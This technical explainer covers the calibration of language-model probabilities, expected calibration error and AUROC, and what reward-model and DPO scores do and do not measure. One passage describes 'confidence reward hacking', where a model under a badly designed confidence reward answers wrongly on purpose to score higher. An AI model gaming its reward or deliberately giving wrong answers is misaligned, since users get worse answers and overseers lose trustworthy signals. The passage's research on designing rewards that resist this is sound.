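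In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu and colleagues (2018) tried to repair this by building the policy's probability π into the discriminator, which becomes e^*f* / (e^*f* + π), and training the function *f*. When the policy matches the expert, D is still 0.5, but this now requires e^*f* to equal the expert's probability. So *f* is ln 0.88 = −0.13 for the path with the view and ln 0.12 = −2.12 for the other. The difference is 1.99, the same weight as before, and it remains after training ends.

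In a task with several steps, however, Gleave and Toyer's derivation shows that *f* is an advantage, not a reward. It depends on where each action eventually leads, so it can misdirect a policy after someone moves the walls of a maze. Fu and colleagues therefore split *f* into a reward for the current state and a potential-shaping term that is meant to absorb the rest. They prove that the split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected. The guarantee does not cover an expert driver who dislikes braking hard, because that preference concerns an action.

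## Is a softmax output a probability, and of what?

A discriminator outputs one number between 0 and 1, which people call a probability. A language model outputs thousands of such numbers at every step, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Engineers use these numbers to decide when a system should decline to answer, which of its claims are likely to be false, and which cases to send to a person. In doing so, they treat the number as the probability that an answer is right. Training justifies only a narrower interpretation, and later stages of training often make that one inaccurate too.

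### Logits and shares

The last layer of the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each option. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into shares:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax exponentiates logits of 2, 1 and 0 to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, to get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax shares always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so they meet the definition of probabilities for any network, including one with random parameters.

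Adding 5 to each logit multiplies all three terms and their total by e⁵, so the shares stay the same. The loss depends only on the shares, so it is invariant to this shift. Logits of −98, −99 and −100 would also give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The shares depend only on the differences between logits, and the loss doesn't determine the size of any single logit. With two options, the share depends on a single difference. Reward models turn two scores into a preference probability in the same way.

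Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, and the shares become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order is the same, but the top share has fallen by 16 percentage points without any retraining.

### What cross-entropy training rewards

Language models first learn from text, with a loss called cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the share that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that "The parcel will arrive on" is followed by "Monday" 70% of the time in the training text and by "Tuesday" 30% of the time. If the model gives "Monday" a share of *q*, the average loss is

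L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The slope is zero where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), so the best share is *q* = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. A loss that is lowest at the true frequency is called proper. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that average cross-entropy is lowest if and only if the shares equal the true frequencies given the input.

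Other objectives lack this property. If the trainers gave one point for each correct word, a model that picked "Monday" with probability *q* would average 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) points, which is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy's softmax output for "Monday" would therefore be 1, even though "Monday" is correct only 70% of the time.

No real network reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, but calibration requires less than that. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that a model is nearly calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce the loss by much, even if a better-informed model could predict far more. For example, if a model gives 0.7 to a set of events and 60% of them happen, changing 0.7 to 0.6 is a simple adjustment that would lower the loss on those events from 0.696 to 0.673.

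The condition has to hold on new data, where large networks can fail to meet it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. For example, doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the top share from 0.67 to 0.87. This lowers the loss when the top option is right, as it almost always is on the training images, but raises the loss when the top option is wrong, which happens more often on new images. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on them got worse.

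### Four events the number could describe

Even a perfect fit only gives the frequency of something in text. Readers may have any of four events in mind.

| Event | When the number is its probability |
| --- | --- |
| This token comes next in text like the training data | Cross-entropy training has left no easy gains |
| This system emits this token next | The system samples from these exact shares |
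| The answer is correct | Tests against known answers show that it is |
| The model "believes" the answer | Depends on a definition of belief, and on tests of it |

In English text, "You can't teach an old dog new" nearly always continues with "tricks". A good text predictor should therefore give "tricks" a share close to 1, whether or not the saying is true. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this saying as an example from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that pairs questions with false but statistically appealing answers. GPT-4 did much better on TruthfulQA after the training that turned it into a chatbot, but the same training made its softmax outputs less calibrated, so they matched less closely how often its answers were correct.

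The second reading is exact only for the sampler in use. At a temperature of 2, the system emits the token whose share is 0.67 only 51% of the time, while a program that always picks the top token emits it every time.

Reading a softmax output as a degree of belief is the hardest interpretation to defend. Belief in an answer shouldn't depend on who proposed it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six chat models an answer to an exam question, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and then asked whether it was correct. The softmax share on "true" averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. When the models chose from phrases such as "high" and "very high", the difference was 27 points. The answers were identical, so at least one number in each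 pair measures something besides belief in the answer.

### One answer, many wordings

Softmax divides probability among strings of text, and one answer can correspond to many strings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "Bathtub", 0.20 to "A bathtub", 0.05 to "Puddle" and 0.02 to "Whirlpool bath". The three strings that express the right idea total 0.72, but a test that compares only the listed options will record "Puddle" as the model's answer.

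Their remedy divides each option's probability by the probability of the same words after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 there and "Puddle" has 0.002, the ratios are 200 and 25, so the right option now scores higher. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33% to 58%. But it lowered accuracy from 74% to 63% on an easier set of school science questions, so it isn't a general way to extract the right answers from a model.

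The split also doesn't always matter. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from other wordings cannot change the chosen option if the total probability outside the list is less than the gap between the top two options. In the bath example, the probability outside the list, including the two unlisted bathtubs, is 0.93 and the gap is only 0.03, so competition can change the chosen option.

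Another approach is to count different wordings of the same answer together. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. For base models, which have learned only to predict text, this confidence was close to the actual accuracy in nearly all tests with short or single-sentence answers, even for models with under a billion parameters.

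The explanation extends the argument about easy gains. If a base model gave answers like "Paris" a probability of 70%, but such answers were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making all of them less likely. To do this from the first token, it must predict which answer it is about to give. That is easy for the capital of France but hard for a maths problem that takes a page of working. Base models were poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning on maths problems. They were usually underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, though it might appear in only six of ten samples.

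### The first token and the written answer

Many multiple-choice tests record whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the first token, and ignore the written answer. Those probabilities describe only the replies that begin with a letter, which may be rare. Suppose a chat model gives 0.90 to "Sure", 0.06 to "C" and 0.03 to "A". The test will record C, although nine replies in ten begin with "Sure" and may go on to choose A.

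Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the first-token method with reading the written answer on six chat models. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the two methods disagreed on up to 66% of opinion questions and on 51% of questions from MMLU, a large exam benchmark. That model's MMLU accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. It refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the first-token method still recorded choices. When the prompt included an example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, although the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

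The mismatch was much smaller for some models, such as Mixtral, at 9% on MMLU. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that when the two methods disagreed, written answers were more robust to changes in the question. An evaluator who wants to use the shortcut can first check it against a sample of written answers.

### How to measure calibration

Evaluators test whether a number is the probability of being correct by using questions with known answers. They group the model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

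| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. A model could get an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 0.68, the overall accuracy, but those scores wouldn't show which answers to check.

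A second measure, AUROC, captures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.65 for the table and 0.5 for the model that always gives 0.68. Replacing the three confidence levels with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 would bring the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.65. Relabelling like this can often repair poor calibration easily, but it can't improve a poor ranking. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), reflects both calibration and ranking, and the relabelling would lower it from 0.22 to 0.20.

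ECE values from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Guo and colleagues used 15 groups and only the confidence in the chosen answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used 10 groups and the confidence in all four options.

### Image classifiers, near and far from the data

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were less calibrated than older, smaller ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network. Dividing the large network's logits by a single temperature, chosen on separate images, reduced its ECE to 1.3%. Accuracy didn't change, because the division kept the options in the same order. But the temperature may not suit images that differ from the ones used to choose it.

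Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common type of network, no fixed temperature can prevent overconfidence everywhere. Far enough from the data, such a network is a linear function, so the gaps between its logits grow in proportion to the distance. If a gap grows by 0.1 per unit, it reaches 10 at a distance of 100, and softmax gives the higher of two options 0.99995. A higher temperature only means that this happens farther from the data.

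Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but the experiments showed a similar problem. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories such as cats and lorries, had an average top share of 0.95 on its own test images. The average was still 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise, where none of the ten categories was right. Softmax shares must sum to 1 over the listed options, so "none of these" gets no share unless the developers add it as an option. Extra training on altered noise images lowered the average to 0.10 on noise, an even split among ten categories, and to 0.26 on house numbers.

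### Calibration after post-training

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, usually supervised training on example conversations followed by reinforcement learning. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base version was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and that post-training hurt its calibration significantly. One would expect this, because a reward for good answers favours putting all the probability on the best one.

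*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a chat model whose calibration looked very poor after reinforcement learning. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests, because the training had mostly made the gaps between logits too large. More intensive reinforcement learning may damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

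Researchers disagree about which stage of training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that the supervised stage did, and that reinforcement learning did little further harm. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that it was still fairly well calibrated after supervised training but much worse after further training on preferences. Both results could be right, because supervised training uses cross-entropy, which pulls the model towards the frequencies in the supervised examples, and the 2023 paper found that poorly distributed synthetic examples did more harm.

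Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer open models. The table gives the ECE on MMLU for four of the six.

| Model | Base | After post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Accuracy rose at every step for all four models. The old finding therefore still holds for these models, but the size of the effect varies so much that nobody can judge how far to discount a model's probabilities just from knowing that it has had post-training.

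### Stated confidence in current models

Developers can also ask a model to write down its confidence, for example "90%". This number is different from a softmax output, which gives the probability that the model writes "90". Nothing in ordinary chatbot training makes a written "90%" correspond to being right 90% of the time.

On some tests the best recent models come close to calibration anyway. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 both had an ECE of about 0.07 and were 76% to 77% accurate, although a human tester had a better ECE. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had an ECE of 0.34. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested systems that search for evidence before they answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100. Its average confidence in those answers was about 98, and about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable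 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material.

Calibration is much worse on harder questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only about 10%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence also grew with difficulty on easier material, and that the models were underconfident on two easy question sets. Their stated confidence changed too little as the questions got harder. A calibration result therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions, and good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration on research problems.

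*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated than those that don't in 33 of 36 settings. The standard way to produce reasoning models is now reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident. These findings are compatible, since a model can be better calibrated than its predecessor and still be overconfident.

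### Rewarding a model for its stated confidence

If training rewards only correct answers, the stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so the reward leaves it unidentified. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score. With a stated confidence of *c*, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

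*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*²

The expected reward has slope 2(*p* − *c*) in *c*, so the model does best by stating a confidence of *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer.

Small changes to the formula can spoil this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, examine what happens if the penalty is too large. With twice the penalty, a correctly stated confidence earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.08 when *p* is 0.4. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns about 0, so the model scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose, and its stated confidence would still be perfectly calibrated. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and show that it can arise on practical datasets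 when rewards are badly designed. Rewards that meet their conditions resist it.

A sound reward doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence will match its accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run of 437 training steps with a Brier-based reward in which the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The run was only lightly tuned. One likely obstacle is that models tend to use only a few confidence values, so the alternatives that training would need to reward rarely come up. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that supervised training on confidence before the reinforcement learning helped. For one method, it raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy on maths from 0.62 to 0.98. In *LLMs Should Express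 Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the errors that remained after calibration training came with low stated confidence. Training can therefore make stated confidence much more informative, but developers have to measure whether it did.

### Abstaining and deferring to people

A threshold set on an uncalibrated number gives a different error rate from the one planned. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested two models on questions from US medical licensing exams. Answers with a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 but only 55% of the time for GPT-3.5. If a clinic had accepted these GPT-3.5 answers and referred less certain ones to a doctor, it would have expected about 4% of the accepted answers to be wrong, but the actual figure would have been about 45%.

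Overconfidence does more harm when errors are worse. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 9. Answering is then worthwhile only above a 90% chance of being right. A system that reports 98% but is right 82% of the time will answer and lose 0.8 points per question on average. Most benchmarks hide this loss. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always at least as good as declining.

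Detectors of hallucinations (fluent but false statements) can flag correct answers and miss false ones. If a model gives 0.40 to "Paris", 0.35 to "It's Paris" and 0.20 to "The capital of France is Paris", a detector that flags any answer below 0.5 will flag all three, even though they are correct and total 0.95. Adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing fixes this, but it can't catch a popular misconception that the model repeats in every sample.

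The best defence of these numbers is that deferral depends more on good ranking than on calibration. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) tested 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. For the ten most accurate, the top softmax share predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 tests, and GPT-4 Turbo had an average AUROC of 0.86. More accurate models ranked their answers better, although they weren't better calibrated. A small set of labelled answers was enough to choose a useful threshold for abstaining. The largest raw logit also predicted correctness better than chance in 78 of 80 tests. However, the loss doesn't determine that logit's value, so it could fail to predict correctness in another model.

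Newer results support this defence. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.81 despite an ECE of 0.33. Another model, Jev, got 14 exam questions in English wrong and gave 12 of those answers a probability below 0.9, so sending every answer below 0.9 to a doctor would have caught most of its mistakes. Khaitan and colleagues found that even on the open conjectures, the model's estimates tended to be higher for the problems it solved.

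Confidence scores that rank inputs well can still be too weak to use for accepting or rejecting them, especially when the inputs are unfamiliar. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. An AUROC doesn't give the error rate at a particular threshold, and whoever sets the threshold needs to know that rate for the inputs the system will meet.

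### Reading the middle layers

Softmax can also produce numbers that no training loss has scored. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds to the values in a list of numbers, and a final output matrix turns that list into logits. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the output matrix to the middle layers as well. Softmax then turns each layer's logits into a set of shares, which can look like the model's changing prediction of the next token.

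Training scores only the last layer's shares, so it doesn't determine the shares that the logit lens gives at earlier layers. Suppose the lens gives logits of 2, 1 and 0 at some layer, so the second option has a share of 0.24. If an earlier layer had added 3 to the second logit, a later layer had subtracted it, and the layers between were unaffected by the change, the lens would give logits of 2, 4 and 0 instead. The second option's share would then be 0.87, but the final output and the loss would be the same.

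*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable. It failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families, and its outputs were hard to interpret even where it seemed to work, because layers can represent the same feature in different ways. The tuned lens therefore uses a small translator for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output, so its shares are the translator's best estimate of that output from what is available at that layer. They can show at which layer "tricks" becomes predictable after "You can't teach an old dog new", but not whether the model treats the saying as true.

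## What does a reward model's score measure?

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its activity at the end of a response into one number, the score. The score is a kind of logit, since training compares two scores through a softmax, and adding the same constant to both doesn't change the result. Because people almost always compare responses to the same prompt, training also does little to determine how scores for different prompts should compare. Developers use the score to pick the best of several responses, filter training data, compare models and steer reinforcement learning, and a score that is reliable for one of these uses can be meaningless for another.

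### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength *p* and assumes that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e^*r* lets the score *r* be any number, and dividing top and bottom by e^(*r*ᵢ) leaves only a difference:

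P(*i* preferred to *j*) = e^(*r*ᵢ) / (e^(*r*ᵢ) + e^(*r*ⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)))

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, derives the loss from this formula. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of

L = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))))

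The loss on a pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind.

A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. So if 88% of labellers prefer one response, the average loss is lowest when its score is about 2 points higher. The difference in scores models the chance that a labeller prefers one response to the other, and it doesn't measure whether either is good. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the two responses are "Sydney" and "Auckland". Most labellers would prefer "Sydney", which is at least in the right country, and a lead of 2 points would describe their choices correctly even though both responses are wrong.

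Lambert's chapter says at one point that reward models output the probability of a text being "of high quality", then explains more accurately in brackets that this means being the chosen answer in a pair. Putting a single score of 3 through the sigmoid function gives 0.95, which is the probability of being chosen over a response with a score of 0. The loss doesn't determine what a response with that score would look like.

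### A free constant for every prompt

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *c*(*x*) be any function of the prompt alone. Define new scores *r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*). For any two responses to the same prompt,

*r*′(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*′(*x*, *y*₂) = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + *c*(*x*) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *c*(*x*) = *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)

The loss depends only on these differences, so it is the same for both sets of scores. Each prompt has its own constant, and the comparisons don't determine any of them.

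Here is what that can do to a developer who wants to keep the best two of four responses.

| Response | Score | Score after subtracting 10 from prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A, first response | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt A, second response | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B, first response | 6 | −4 |
| Prompt B, second response | 5 | −5 |

A developer who selects by the original scores gets both of B's responses, while selecting by the altered scores gives both of A's. Both pairs have a difference of 1 and a loss of 0.31 in each column, so the developer couldn't determine which column to use by making more comparisons within the two prompts.

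The constants make no difference when someone picks the best of several responses to one prompt, but they can affect averages over different prompts. If one chatbot answered mostly A-type prompts and another mostly B-type prompts, their average scores would reflect the constants as well as the answers. Some developers subtract a single number from all scores so that the starting model's average is zero, but this doesn't change the gaps between prompts.

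### The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human feedback: maximise the expected reward, minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from a reference model's. The best policy for this goal is

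π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

where Z(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β ln Z(*x*)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Training can therefore apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the log ratios. The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is the model's implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

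The implicit reward differs from the reward that produced the policy by β ln Z(*x*), which is constant for each prompt. For prompts A and B, suppose that β = 1 and the reference model gives each prompt's two responses a probability of 50% each. Scores of 1 and 0 change these probabilities to 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 6 and 5, or −4 and −5. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.38 and −0.62 for both prompts. Keeping the two responses with the highest implicit rewards would now mean keeping one from each prompt, which is a third answer from the same comparisons.

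This is harmless for training a policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by such constants lead to the same best policy. It matters when someone reads the log ratio as a grade. An implicit reward of zero means the response is as likely as it was under the reference model, and a positive one means it has become more likely. A poor response can become more likely if the alternatives were worse.

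### Selecting data across prompts

The loss doesn't determine the constants, but every trained network still ends up with particular ones. The same parameters score every prompt, so what the network learns about good answers to one question also affects its scores on others. The resulting constants could be noise or useful. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by pooling responses to many prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest scores, and averaging their human ratings. They separately measured pair accuracy, which is how often a reward model ranks two responses to the same prompt in the same order as the human ratings. Their main data came from HelpSteer, where people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

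In one experiment they trained the constants deliberately. The average squared error between scores and ratings on one prompt has two parts:

squared error = spread of the errors within the prompt + (mean score − mean rating)²

If the ratings are 3 and 1 and the scores are 5 and 3, each score is 2 too high. The errors have no spread, so the first part is 0, and the second part is 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version of the network on both parts with the correct mean ratings, another with the mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and a third without the second part, which left its constants unconstrained, as Bradley–Terry training does. All versions had the same starting parameters, data, data order and number of updates. The researchers trained each version five times at two sizes, on 5,239 prompts with four responses each, and tested on 1,123 new prompts.

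| Network size | Gain in selected rating over no means | Gain over shuffled means | Pair accuracy, correct means | Pair accuracy, no means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.095 | 0.122 | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.753 | 0.761 |

At the larger size, the responses selected by the version with correct means had an average rating 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without means (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The version without means had the best pair accuracy at both sizes but still selected worse data. A developer choosing between the two with an ordinary benchmark such as RewardBench, which compares responses to the same prompt, would probably have picked the wrong one. The shuffled version is a control that shows the gain comes from having the right means, not just from having a target for them. The gain is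 modest compared with the increase of 0.37 to 0.50 points on another part of HelpSteer from selecting by the scores of released reward models instead of at random.

Removing the constants from ordinary reward models' scores can make the models worse at selecting helpful responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six released reward models. They generated twelve reference responses to each prompt with two small language models, then subtracted the references' mean score from the score of every response to that prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the helpfulness of the selected set for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The responses that entered the selection had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced. Two current chat models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses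 as judges when their scores were adjusted in the same way.

The two largest drops, 0.33 and 0.26, were in Skywork models trained on pairwise preferences, and this kind of training doesn't determine the constants. So the constants can carry information about which prompts had the better responses, just as the raw logits predicted correctness. The training loss doesn't guarantee such information in either case, since another network could have the same loss and useless constants.

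Much of the variation also seems not to be information of this kind. In a later dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores. For five of the six, a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Better responses in HelpSteer2 may explain some of that increase. It is also unclear how much language models benefit from better selection of their training data, because those fine-tuned on the two kinds of filtered data performed about equally in a preliminary test.

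### Scores on a common scale

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to get comparable scores by training a network on users' reactions to single responses. They took real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection and had a language model sort users' follow-up messages into four levels of satisfaction: 1 for rejecting the response, 2 for correcting an error, 3 for engaging with it, and 4 for expressing satisfaction. Discarding unclear cases left about 186,000 labelled responses. The network estimates the probabilities that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is the expected level, which equals 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

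WildReward's score has a meaningful zero and unit. Moving all the scores for one prompt up or down would change the loss, because the labels belong to single responses rather than to pairs. On 948 held-out responses from different conversations, WildReward separated positive from negative reactions considerably better than models trained on pairs. However, it had an advantage because those responses had gone through the same labelling process as its training data. In the Poolwise tests on HelpSteer, WildReward selected a set with an average rating of 3.24, while the averages for the six other models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33.

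The score also measures how a WildChat user would probably react, which is narrower than quality. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints, a tiny fraction of the total. Without the corrections, the smaller version's accuracy on tests where refusing was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Each step between levels also adds one point to the score, although nothing in the data shows that moving from rejection to correction is worth as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction.

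Another option is to have people compare responses to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so labellers should get more of the comparisons right. Their proof assumes that a difference of a given size is equally easy to see whether the responses are to the same prompt or to different ones. This is doubtful when one response explains a tax form and the other is a poem. But such comparisons would at least fix the constants for different prompts relative to each other, which comparisons within a prompt can't do.

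### Does only the order matter?

Sun and colleagues also set out the assumptions about labellers needed to derive the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a fixed utility, each labeller adds a personal bias to each response, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference followed a standard normal distribution instead, an 88% preference would correspond to a score difference of 1.18, not 2. The choice of distribution also changes the ratios between score differences. The score difference for a 99% preference is 2.3 times that for an 88% preference under the logistic assumption (4.60 versus 2), but 2.0 times under the normal one (2.33 versus 1.18). Comparisons of score differences therefore depend partly on an assumption about human error that developers rarely check.

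When labellers nearly always agree, their judgements no longer determine the scale of the scores. If everyone prefers the same response, no finite score difference is best, just as no finite reward weight fitted the expert who always took the path with the view. Developers usually collect one judgement per pair, so every pair in their data looks unanimous, and a large enough network can keep increasing the score differences for as long as training runs. Small errors in estimating a preference also affect the scores more when the preference is nearly unanimous. Overestimating it by half a percentage point changes the score difference by 0.02 if the true figure is 50%, and by 0.70 if it is 99%.

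*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bradley–Terry training made the sizes of the network's internal activations vary more widely and produced extreme scores. To counter this, it adds a penalty that pulls the total score of each training batch towards zero. In one experiment, a language model trained with the resulting reward model wrote responses that were 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots, rose by 7%. Because batches mix prompts, the penalty also discourages adding a large constant to all the scores for one prompt. This is only a convention, since the labellers' comparisons give no information about those constants.

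Sun and colleagues think that most of this looseness doesn't matter, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They are right about picking the best of several responses, since any increasing change to the scores leaves the winner the same. As evidence, they report more than 12,000 runs in which an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response will win did well as an alternative to Bradley–Terry training. But all of these runs evaluated the reward models by best-of-*n* selection, where order is enough.

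Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the sizes of the differences between scores. In the DPO formula with β = 1 and a reference model that splits 50–50 between two responses, the trained model gives the higher-scoring response 88% if its score is 2 higher. Doubling all the scores raises that to 98%, even though their order stays the same. Moreover, the order that Sun and colleagues ask for covers pairs of responses to different prompts, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't establish it.

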